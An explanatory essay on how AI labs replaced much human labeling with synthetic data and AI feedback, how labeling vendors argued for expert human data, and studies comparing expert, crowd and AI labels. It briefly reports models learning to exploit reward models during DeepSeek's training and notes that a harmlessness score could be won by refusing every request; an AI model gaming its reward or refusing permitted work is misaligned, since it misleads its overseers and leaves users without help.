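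By July 2024, models were writing most of Meta's training examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how labelers supplied prompts, the current model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each, and a reward model trained on human comparisons picked the best one. Meta then trained on that answer as if it were a human-written demonstration. Through the reward model, labelers' preferences determined which machine-written answers the next model would learn to imitate.

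Labelers still did some writing. After choosing the better of two answers, they could edit it themselves or tell the model what to fix. Meta ranked the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, so a single task yielded three comparisons. Correcting a decent answer is presumably quicker than writing one from scratch, and the reward model can learn from the correction what the chosen answer lacked.

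Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. In its paper, Meta acknowledges that intensive human labeling could in theory have fixed the model's coding problems, but calls synthetic data cheaper, easier to scale and "unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators". Scale had turned to Mercor for software engineers earlier that year, so the industry was evidently paying for experts while also looking for ways to avoid relying on them.

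Training the largest Llama 3 model on code it had generated didn't help and could make it worse, so Meta tested the code by running it. Software checked the syntax, and the program had to pass tests the model wrote. If it failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

Llama 3 could read up to 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel. Meta judged it largely impractical to have people read and label such long texts because the work was tedious, so it relied mostly on earlier versions of Llama 3 to write questions, answers and summaries. These long examples made up only 0.1% of the fine-tuning data.

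### Nvidia's 20,000 human examples

Few developers could have paid for 1.4 million comparisons. Touvron and colleagues themselves list the cost of human labeling among the obstacles to alignment research in the wider community. Nvidia offered developers a cheaper alternative in June 2024, when it released its Nemotron-4 models with the software it had used to generate their training data.

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-labeled examples for alignment, and models generated over 98% of the data. Half of the human-labeled examples were used for supervised fine-tuning. The other half was HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to filter and rank the other models' output. Rating the five qualities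 separately helped the reward model distinguish helpful answers from merely long ones.

Nvidia's stated reasons were cost, time, and the declining usefulness of free datasets as models improved. It could certainly have afforded more labelers. A university or a small open project often can't afford them, but Nvidia's license lets anyone use the models' output to train another model.

Such a project still depends on human feedback, even if it never deals with a vendor. The people who rated HelpSteer2's 10,000 examples influence every model trained on data that Nvidia's reward model has selected. If those raters shared a bias, it could spread much further than it would from a dataset that only one lab used.

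### DeepSeek replaces the judge with a program

Meta's code tests and OpenAI's arithmetic problems had already shown that some answers can be checked without a human or AI judge. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek used such checks to train a model to reason, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, was given no demonstrations at this stage. It received a verifiable reward if its final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or its code passed the tests, and another reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

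For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each reward r with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all 16 answers have the right format. If four are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, they earn the same reward, and training has no basis for favoring any of them.

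R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded answers. Labelers spending a minute on each answer would have needed nearly 89,000 hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek cites the difficulty of collecting human-written reasoning at scale, but it mainly argues that human examples hold a model back by introducing people's cognitive biases and limiting it to human ways of thinking. R1-Zero's scores show that a model can learn to reason well without new human demonstrations, but not that human examples would have made it worse. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Training for the final version, R1, began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.

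DeepSeek also avoided AI feedback for these problems. It had found that models learn to exploit a reward model during long training, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power. A program that checks a numerical answer is much harder to exploit.

Most conversation can't be checked like this, so DeepSeek went back to a reward model for helpfulness. It trained this model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model, V3. DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times, put the answers in random order in case V3 favored one position, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also matched the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers across the dataset. AI judges evidently need some of the same precautions as human ones. Even then, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer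 led the model to exploit them.

### Instructions for labelers become instructions for models

OpenAI had used human comparisons for cases with no answer key, such as messages from people asking about self-harm. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains why its researchers wanted an alternative. Collecting the data was slow and expensive, and the data went out of date when safety policies changed. Where the instructions were vague, labelers relied on their personal biases. Some preferred answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

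The replacement grew out of the paperwork for labelers. Researchers who write labeling instructions have to make them specific enough for different people to reach the same judgment, and Mu and colleagues observe that such instructions are also ideal for prompting a model. They split their policy into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and had a model estimate the probability that each was true of an answer. The final reward is:

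total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The φ terms are mostly these probabilities, and each w is a weight. Suppose the weights are 1 for an apology, 2 for a clear refusal and −2 for judgmental language. A refusal with probabilities of 0.95 for an apology, 0.98 for a clear refusal and 0.90 for judgmental language earns 1.11 points from the rules. If the judgmental language is removed and its probability falls to 0.05, the refusal earns 2.81.

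OpenAI's researchers labeled only 518 answers themselves to refine the grader's prompts. The approach needed a strong model, because average accuracy on those answers was 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the largest. Labelers still provided the comparisons for ordinary helpfulness. Mu and colleagues gave cost, speed and quality as their reasons for using AI feedback. Part of the quality problem, as with Anthropic's evasive chatbot, was that the lab hadn't told labelers precisely what it wanted.

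Written policies have since become more central to training. The 16 principles of 2022 were improvised for research, whereas the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes in detail the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic now treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's behavior and uses it at various stages of training, a practice that grew out of techniques the company has used since 2023.

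It is much harder to find out what labelers still do, because a lab can publish every principle it gives its models without disclosing how many people it pays to check the results. Chalkidis found that labs increasingly relied on model-generated data for alignment, including to teach models to reason about how to behave without giving them examples of human reasoning. In recent documents, labs had also stopped disclosing how they collected human feedback, which Chalkidis warns may hide the labor involved.

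## How did vendors argue for expert human feedback against synthetic feedback?

AI feedback and synthetic data let labs train models with fewer human labels, so the companies that sell those labels had to explain why labs should keep buying them. Surge could rely largely on an argument Chen had already made against cheap crowds, that a little careful work is worth more than a lot of careless work. The argument applied just as well to text that a model had generated in bulk.

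Vendors' executives tend to use "synthetic data" for both the training text a model writes and the judgments it makes, though a lab can use one without the other. A model whose essays make poor training material might still be a decent judge of people's essays, so evidence against model-written text doesn't count against AI feedback.

### What each company says models lack

Chen has long called his competitors "body shops". In July 2025 he told the investment podcast 20VC (2025) that they hire anybody with a computer science PhD and pass them along to labs, but can't measure the quality of their work. According to the host's summary, Chen also said that models trained heavily on synthetic data do well on benchmark-style problems but terribly in real use. He said a couple of thousand good human-labeled examples are worth more than 10 million synthetic ones. He seems to have been milder that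 month on another podcast, No Priors, where, according to a summary, he called synthetic data a useful supplement that often falls short in quality.

When Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, spoke at Stanford in January 2022, Stanford eCorner's *Better AI Through Better Data* (2022) described the company as combining a machine-learning labeling system with human insight. By May 2024, when Scale raised $1 billion, Wang was talking about data scarcity. "We should not be data-constrained in getting to GPT-10," AIwire (2024) quoted him as saying. Scale claimed in its press release that as models improve, the quality, quantity and complexity of the data they need increase exponentially. Fortune (2024) reported that Scale had also begun hiring experts in different fields to produce specialized data.

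According to *Feeding the machine*, Mercor's Foody dismisses Surge and Scale as legacy crowdsourcers in an era of highly paid experts. Mercor makes the case for professionals on its website, *Frontier data for frontier AI*: "When model capabilities reach their limits, progress depends on data quality."

Jemma White, chief operating officer of Prolific, thinks the trend toward using experts will pass. Two Oxford PhD students started the company as a way to find participants for academic studies. In an interview with Sacra after Meta bought a stake in Scale, White said that models are already starting to surpass the experts who trained them (Asplund, *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*). She said that labs will next need help with personality, behavior and culture, and that people will always have to check that synthetic data and the models trained on it are safe.

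| Company | What models need, according to its executives | What the company can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | Subtle judgments of quality | Labelers whose work its software measures |
| Scale | Far more data, increasingly from experts | A large workforce and labeling software |
| Mercor | Professional knowledge | Bankers, lawyers, consultants and doctors |
| Prolific | Personality and cultural understanding | About 200,000 people with detailed personal profiles |

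Each company reports a shortage of what it sells. That doesn't make any of them wrong, since people also start companies because they have noticed a real shortage, as Chen says he did. But White and Foody disagree about where demand is going, and a lab that agreed with White would not sign a long contract for cardiologists.

### Do the right people catch errors that others miss?

This is the easiest of the vendors' claims to test. A researcher could plant known errors in some answers and see who finds them. The results would weaken the claim if ordinary labelers with enough time and a search engine, or a model, found as many errors as the experts did.

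Surge AI published audits of other people's datasets. It first audited GoEmotions, for which Google had people label 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions. Surge took 1,000 comments at random, asked its own workers whether each label was reasonable, and found serious errors in 308. Some of the labels are hard to defend, such as annoyance for "hell yeah my brother" and anger for "aggressively tells friend I love them." Surge's post ends by inviting readers who have had trouble getting good data to follow the company.

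The Next Web (2022) noted in its coverage of the audit that Google had sent the comments to an outside company for labeling. Surge was therefore judging another supplier's work, using employees it had chosen, who could see the label they were checking. With 1,000 comments, the margin of sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way, but that doesn't account for any bias in the judging. A fairer audit would have mixed Google's labels with Surge's and asked people who worked for neither company to judge them without knowing which were which.

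Even if all 308 errors are real, the audit supports hiring labelers who are familiar with the material rather than labelers with credentials. Google's labelers were native English speakers in India, and they often missed American slang, sarcasm and politics. Surge's solution was to hire Americans who spent a lot of time on Reddit.

Google had also shown its labelers each comment without the name of the forum or the post it replied to. One of Surge's examples is a joke about the size of a bodybuilder's trapezius muscles, which is baffling without the photograph. Better labelers might also have failed given the same text, so some of the blame belongs to whoever designed the task, as with Anthropic's evasive chatbot.

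Surge AI next audited HellaSwag, a widely used benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scenario. The company sampled 300 questions and found errors in 107, or 36%. It counted a question as faulty if a supposedly wrong continuation was at least as good as the official answer, or if a reader could rule out a wrong continuation without seeing the scenario, usually because the text was gibberish. The second kind of fault weakens the test but doesn't make the official answer wrong, so the share of questions with wrong answers must be below 36%.

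Surge was right that HellaSwag was a poor benchmark. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), a study independent of labeling companies, also found severe flaws by running experiments with part of the question removed. Surge, which sells human evaluation, concluded that labs should use it to measure their models.

Humans may not need to do most of the searching, however. The researchers Koyejo and Truong used statistics to find benchmark questions that unusually many models got wrong, then had a language model explain what might be wrong with the questions. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), 84% of the questions they flagged across nine benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. People still had to confirm the flaws, but reviewing a short list of suspicious questions takes far fewer hours than reading the whole test. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method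 missed.

Advertised credentials are weaker evidence than the audits. In *Feeding the machine*, Dzieza and Field report that Surge advertises its Fields Medalists, Supreme Court litigators and Harvard historians, Mercor its Goldman analysts and McKinsey consultants, and Handshake its physicists from Berkeley and Stanford. A lab can learn from such a list who has signed up, but not how many of its comparisons the Fields Medalists did or whether they read both answers. Chen makes almost the same objection when he criticizes rivals for trusting in PhDs.

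### Does synthetic data repeat its source's faults?

The common-sense version of this claim is that a student can't learn what the teacher doesn't know. The statistical version became famous as "model collapse" after a study in Nature. As Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* explains, a model tends to leave out rare cases when it generates data. A second model trained on that data has fewer examples of them to learn from, and after several rounds the output becomes narrow and full of errors.

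A small example shows how the rare cases get lost. Suppose a certain kind of question makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original examples, and a model that copies these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them is of that kind is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model learns only from the new examples, it has a 37% chance of never seeing that kind of question. Keeping the original human examples in the training data prevents this. The experiments in *Collapse or Thrive* also confirmed that managing how a model uses the available data can contain the problem.

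Better evidence against the vendors would be a model that learns from synthetic data and avoids mistakes made by the model that produced the data. Checking the data can make this possible. Meta kept only the generated code that passed its tests, so Llama 3 was trained on examples that were better than the model's average attempt.

Chen's comparison between 2,000 human examples and 10 million synthetic ones leaves out this checking. Taken literally, it implies that each human example is more useful than 5,000 synthetic ones, but the summary doesn't specify the task, the model or how the synthetic data was filtered. The No Priors summary adds that many of Surge's customers find only a small percentage of such data useful. If that is 1%, 10 million examples contain 100,000 good ones, fifty times as many as in the human set. The customer still has to find them, which a program can do for code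 or arithmetic. For advice about a sick parent, a lab would probably use a reward model, and reward models usually learn from human labels at some stage, as Nvidia's did. Chen's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where nobody can write an automatic check.

A lab that trains large models could easily afford to run this comparison on a single task. At the $142.50 an hour estimated earlier for Mercor's experts, 2,000 examples that take an hour each would cost $285,000. The lab could train one copy of a model on the human examples and another on the synthetic ones, then have outsiders compare the results without knowing which was which.

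### Selling both

Vendors use a fair amount of automation themselves. In 2022 Chen told Gillian Diebold of the Center for Data Innovation that Surge offered customers a system in which models "take over more and more of the labeling process" as data came in, so costs would no longer rise in line with volume (*5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*). Scale lists synthetic data among its products, according to Sacra's *Surge gains from independence and quality*. Prolific may one day advise customers whether a project needs synthetic data, human data or a mixture, though it has a financial interest in recommending human data because it sells access to 200,000 people.

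Vendors argue that human and synthetic data complement each other. White told Asplund that synthetic data might even increase demand for human data, because somebody has to validate the synthetic data. As an example, White said the AI company Cohere uses a lot of synthetic data but still needs people to guide and check it.

If White is right, labs that generate more data should also buy more human work, but the evidence is mixed. Meta bought a great many comparisons after its models took over much of the writing, while Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-labeled examples. White can truthfully say that both still needed people, but 20,000 examples wouldn't bring in enough revenue to sustain a vendor.

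### Can anyone automate taste?

Chen's favorite example is an eight-line poem about the moon. A careless buyer checks only whether it is a poem, has eight lines and mentions the moon. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini on the path* (2025), he says Surge wants to know whether the poem is surprising, moving and full of subtle imagery. He thinks the labs with more taste understand this, and that their taste shows in their models.

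The point about checklists is reasonable, since they can reward a dull poem for having the right number of lines. But showing that taste can't be automated would require comparing a model's judgment with that of skilled readers. If two poets, judging separately, prefer the same poem 60% of the time, then by this measure a model that agrees with each of them 60% of the time is as good a substitute for one poet as the other poet is. The test gets easier when poets agree less, because the model has a lower rate of agreement to match.

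Chen argued on a podcast produced by the software company Weights & Biases that agreement between labelers is a flawed measure of quality in difficult work such as poetry and mathematics. His objection is reasonable, because two mediocre readers may both prefer the most obvious poem. But a lab still has to tell an original reader from a careless one, which is partly why OpenAI had relied on agreement.

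Surge instead monitors its workers closely. Chen told Lenny's Podcast that it collects thousands of signals, including keystrokes, speed and reviews of the work, and feeds them into software that predicts who is good at which task. Surge also trains models on workers' output to see whether the models improve. This automates part of the judgment that Chen says is hard to automate. Surge recommends human evaluation, which it also sells, because somebody has to read a model's poems to find out whether they have improved. A lab can do that reading itself instead of relying on Surge to evaluate the effect of its own data.

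Surge AI is most critical of the general public's taste. On the website LMArena, anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and labs like to quote the resulting rankings. Chen compared optimizing for LMArena to designing a model for people who buy tabloids at the grocery store. In a post attacking the site, Surge AI says it examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

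If each vote was a choice between two answers, voters choosing at random would also have disagreed with Surge about half the time. But when OpenAI's researchers compared summaries in 2020, they disagreed with each other in about 27% of cases, so ordinary differences of opinion could account for roughly half of the disagreement Surge found. Surge also doesn't report how it selected the votes or whether its judges knew which answer had won.

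One of its examples can be checked without judges. A voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a recipe for the rectangular pan would make far too much batter for the round one.

Researchers outside the vendors have criticized LMArena on other grounds. According to The Decoder, Singh, Nan and colleagues examined more than 2 million comparisons and argued that opaque procedures gave large companies an advantage, a claim LMArena disputes. They also wrote that large-scale evaluation by users can be valuable when "done right". Surge considers the reliance on unpaid volunteers a flaw that nobody can fix. Surge supplies paid evaluators, so it has more to gain from that conclusion than from better procedures.

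### Will labs always need human data?

On Lenny's Podcast, Chen said AI wouldn't make his workers unnecessary before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. He called this almost true by definition, because a model that falls short of AGI still has more to learn. He expected AGI to take a decade or more. White was confident that demand for human data would last at least ten years.

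Chen's definition doesn't show that models need paid labelers, since a model may have more to learn but be able to learn it another way. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, improved at mathematics by having a program check its answers. A continuing need for some human judgment also doesn't imply a need for much of it. OpenAI's researchers wrote their safety grader's prompts with the help of 518 answers they had labeled themselves, which is too little work to support a billion-dollar industry.

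One testable version of the vendors' claim is that labs' spending on human data will keep rising as models improve. The evidence so far supports it. Industry insiders and investors gave Dzieza and Field rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, and Mercor's revenue grew strongly in 2026. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told them that if the labs were right about AI, better performance would reduce the need for human data until people were no longer needed at all. He saw the opposite happening, and predicted that high-quality human data in each field would become the main bottleneck.

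Spending on human data is an imperfect test of whether labs need it. A lab that spends billions on computing might buy human data it could do without, because the data is comparatively cheap. But if spending on human data fell for several years while models kept improving at tasks that have no automatic check, it would be hard to argue that the data was indispensable.

Vendors need their data to improve models, or labs will stop buying it, but not so generally that labs never need to buy more. Foody's account of AI progress fits both needs. He told The Verge that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", meaning that practice at one kind of task helps only with similar ones. If so, a lab that wanted a model to do tax returns would have to buy tax data, even if it had already bought accounting data.

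Scale similarly sells tests that show developers where their models are weak, in the hope that they will then buy the missing data from Scale, according to its head of research, Bing Liu. Mercor also publishes its own benchmarks, on which the best models still get some questions wrong. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the weaknesses these tests find may still be real.

### What happened to Appen

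Growing demand for human data doesn't protect the companies that supply it. The Australian company Appen was once a giant of data labeling. Its market value fell 97%, from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by December 2025. Dzieza and Field report that Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon provided 80% of its revenue. If they spent equal amounts, losing any one would have cost Appen 16% of its revenue.

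Appen lost nearly all its value in the same years that labs were discovering how useful human feedback could be. Labs evidently needed human data, but not from Appen. Dzieza and Field cite the company as an example of how a change in training technique or the loss of a customer can ruin a business in this industry, but they don't establish which did more damage. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen has since found customers among Chinese model builders. Palazzolo also notes that labs have cut their spending on labelers from time to time, and that vendors are important to AI but "not absolutely crucial".

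Today's vendors face the same danger. Foody has compared Mercor's reliance on a few customers to that of the chipmaker Nvidia, which gets 61% of its revenue from four customers. An executive in this position has good reason to keep telling labs that human data is indispensable and that competitors' human data is no good, especially when a customer is considering whether a model could do the work instead.

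### Did any of this persuade a lab?

Surge has several stories about customers who were slow to notice problems with their models. The HellaSwag post describes an unnamed team that used academic benchmarks to decide which models to launch. Human evaluation contradicted the benchmarks on half of those decisions, and the team's latest model was worse than the one from a year before. On 20VC, Chen described companies that had trained on synthetic data for a year before realizing how many problems it had caused. He told another podcast that one leading lab's models had been getting worse for 6 to 12 months without anyone knowing (Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025)).

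If true, these stories would be good evidence that a vendor changed how labs measure or train their models. But the customers are unnamed, so nobody can check the stories with them. Confidentiality may well be the reason, since labs don't like to publicize a year of wasted work.

The best public evidence is a Surge AI case study about Anthropic. In it, Surge says that Anthropic tried several labeling platforms, found that they lacked expertise in language models, and chose Surge after hearing about its work with other labs. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan is quoted calling Surge "an excellent partner" that understood the challenges of training such models. His quote supports the claim that Anthropic was pleased with the service, but the explanation of why it rejected the other platforms comes only from Surge, which also accuses "other data labeling companies" of setting customers back by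 years. Surge later updated the page, replacing a boast that Claude surpassed ChatGPT with one about Claude 3 and GPT-4, but didn't change its account of the switch.

Sacra's *Surge Displacing Scale in RLHF* describes Surge as reportedly replacing Scale in Anthropic's feedback work, and connects this with a shift toward smaller groups of better labelers. The change of vendor counts here as reported, and the explanation for it comes mainly from Surge, which benefited. Surge also says that word of mouth from other labs brought Anthropic in, more than any argument about synthetic data.

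Anthropic has continued to pay for professional judgment. Business Insider reported that Anthropic was using feedback from about 1,000 software engineers, hired through the vendor Snorkel AI, to improve its coding tool. Two of the engineers said they earned $280 per task. This shows that Anthropic thinks engineers' opinions are worth the money. It may have based that view on its own results, which would be a better reason than any claim a chief executive made on a podcast.

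There is no comparable evidence that a vendor's arguments led a lab to change its *training method*. In the papers on InstructGPT, Constitutional AI, Llama, Nemotron-4 and DeepSeek-R1, researchers explain their choices by cost, speed, label quality and what happened when they tried the alternatives. None of the papers cites a vendor's case against synthetic data. Anthropic, the customer in Surge's case study, used Surge's workers to test its models in the same project in which it had an AI, rather than people, make the harmlessness comparisons. The case study praises human feedback at length but doesn't mention the AI's role in that project.

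## Does expert human feedback train better models than AI feedback?

Vendors could be right that expert feedback trains better models, even if they never persuaded a lab. In a good test, professionals, ordinary labelers and an AI would each judge the same pairs of answers, and researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each set of choices. Researchers have run parts of this experiment, but apparently not all of it.

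The debate tends to merge three questions: whether experts judge answers better than ordinary labelers, whether people judge better than models, and whether people write better answers than models. For example, the vendor micro1 responded to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) with a blog post, *Why AI Feedback Can’t Replace RLHF*, whose subtitle is about why AI can't replace "Human Experts". But the 2023 paper, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, compared AI feedback with ordinary labelers' choices and didn't test expert feedback.

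Whether people write better than models depends on the task. Google's raters preferred its trained models' summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 80% of the time. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared longer pieces of work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and judged the best model's work as good as or better than a human expert's 47.6% of the time. Neither result shows which text would be better to train on. Readers may also like an answer that plainly isn't human, so *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked 100 students separately which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would endorse.

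### AI feedback against ordinary labelers

Lee and colleagues trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, give helpful answers and avoid harmful ones. For each task, one reward model learned from human choices between pairs of responses, which OpenAI collected in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022. Another learned from the largest PaLM 2's choices on the same pairs. That model tended to favor a response because of its position, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human raters then judged the finished models.

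| Human raters' verdict | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to that of the model before feedback | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answer preferred to that of the model before feedback | 63% | 64% |
| Answer rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

On the first two tasks, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Feedback had made the summaries longer, which raters may have liked, but the two kinds of feedback performed about equally well after correcting for length.

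The result for harmlessness is harder to interpret. Raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless without considering whether it was helpful, so a model could score well by refusing every request. In addition, the human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 project, where labelers and researchers often disagreed.

Lee and colleagues estimated that one summary comparison costs $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a person. The AI price is for GPT-4 reading each pair twice at 2023 rates. The human price comes from Google Cloud's labeling service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words. Neither price includes the cost of setting up the work or training labelers.

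Google builds AI models and had an interest in the result, but the experiment is good evidence that AI could replace the ordinary labelers of the time on common tasks. Surge claims its labelers are better than those, and Mercor supplies professionals.

### Experts against two vendors

The best direct comparison of experts with vendors' labelers is *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had several sources read the same 2,000 Amazon reviews and list what each product could be used for. They then trained the same small model on each set of labels and scored it from 0 to 1 on other reviews.

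| Who labeled the training data | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.618 |
| Experts | 0.598 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.541 |
| Vendor A | 0.296 |
| Vendor B | 0.179 |

The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is not statistically significant, but both vendors did much worse. Their labelers often missed uses that a review mentioned, listing a use for 24% and 18% of reviews, compared with about 30% for the experts.

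This result supports the vendors' claim that it matters who does the labeling, although it reflects badly on two vendors. But the experts were the researchers themselves, who had studied the task and written its instructions. They had no professional qualifications in the subject matter, such as what a tablet computer is for. OpenAI's 2020 summary project also got better labels by teaching people the task, so the advantage that vendors attribute to credentials may come partly from training.

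The experts also wrote the answer key for the test, which probably helped their score. GPT-4 needed very little expert work, but its instructions did include six examples the experts had labeled. Amazon paid for labeling and computing in preliminary experiments. The task was to extract facts from text, so the result may not apply to choosing between two chatbot answers.

### Skywork combines people and models

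In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people and AI together on a much larger scale. Skywork AI, a Chinese company, gathered 40 million preference comparisons, mostly from public datasets of uneven quality, and tried to work out which labels to trust.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons. In each round, people labeled a "gold" set under strict rules. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. AI models then labeled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold examples in their instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and looked for more comparisons like the ones it had got wrong. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the number of similar comparisons they fetched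 was:

8 if p is 0.5 or less, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A mistake therefore added eight new comparisons, while a correct choice added three if made with 70% confidence and one if made with 95% confidence.

The second stage used no human labelers. Reward models from the first stage, including one trained only on human-checked labels, screened the remaining comparisons, and AI judges reviewed doubtful cases. This left 26 million comparisons. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model tested, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

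The researchers also tested what happened without the human part. Filtering new comparisons with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be noise. Filtering them with people raised it by 2.3 points. A further test varied the help that labelers received:

| What labelers had to work with | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
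| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full rules | 3.2 |

Each row used a different set of comparisons, and in an earlier check the sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may only reflect differences between the sets. People who saw only the two answers did about as badly as the AI judges did on their own, while people with good instructions and AI assistance did much better. The same people did all three versions, so their qualifications can't explain the difference.

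Both tests cover only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process without people would have been impractical. Liu and colleagues also suggest that their AI judges may not have been good enough, and newer ones might add more than 0.1 points.

Another of Skywork's results partly supports Surge's Edwin Chen. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons didn't improve on the starting model, whereas about 290,000 filtered ones were enough to beat the best earlier open model. A small amount of carefully prepared data can therefore be more useful than a lot of carelessly prepared data. But AI models, guided by human examples, produced most of the labels in the smaller set, so Chen is wrong if he means that machine-made data is always carelessly prepared.

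### Paying people only for the hard cases

If AI can label the easy comparisons, a lab could save its labelers for the hard ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft, which has an interest in making fine-tuning cheaper for its customers. GPT-4o first labeled every comparison, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. Comparisons were good candidates for a person to check when GPT-4o's label didn't fit the pattern the reward model had learned from the rest. The researchers added the human labels, gave them extra weight, trained a new reward model and repeated the process. People labeled only 6 to 7% of the comparisons.

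The figures below show how often each finished model beat the version that had no preference training:

| Source of labels | Anthropic's chatbot data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people checking a random few | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people checking the doubtful few | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Surprisingly, the targeted mixture beat the all-human labels, even though its human labels came from the same data. Xu and colleagues think their method removed some of the noise in those labels. However, another AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged this final test, and it may have been biased toward models trained partly on AI feedback.

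Some human labels were still necessary. On the chatbot data, the reward model's accuracy was about 75% after five rounds without human labels, but rose to 87.7% after five rounds with targeted ones. Choosing the right comparisons for humans to label also mattered. When Google pooled all its human and AI labels for summaries, it got no improvement over human labels alone.

At Google's prices, labeling every comparison with AI and having humans also label 6% of them would cost about $0.10 per comparison, compared with $0.67 for human labels alone. A vendor would lose 94% of the order, though it could try charging more for the difficult comparisons that remain.

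Miranda, Wang and colleagues at Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, reached a similar result in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025). They had both human and AI labels for 10,000 comparisons, and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two. The best mixture worked better than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most with requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Perhaps AI handles the simplest requests well enough, and people also struggle with the hardest ones.

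### Can a model grade like a professional?

*Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that studies of AI labelers had mostly used standard language tasks. GDPval is a much harder test, with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals needed over an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5 and compared its judgments with the professionals' on 208 of the 220 public tasks, leaving out 12 that the grader couldn't handle reliably.

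If H is the professional's verdict and A is the grader's, each scored 1 when the model's work wins, 0 when the human's wins and 0.5 for a tie, then:

agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

The grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. OpenAI describes the grader as within 5% of human agreement, which makes the gap sound smaller than it is. Chance agreement on this measure is 50%, so the grader scored 15.7 points above chance, about three-quarters of the professionals' 20.8. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

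AI judges did better at marking law exams. For *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts and a group of AI judges marked the same 50 answers. The researchers used a method from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether that expert or the AI comes closer to the others. The AI group's mark was closer to the average of the other two experts' marks on 36, 34 or 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out. The researchers concluded that the AI group could replace the experts.

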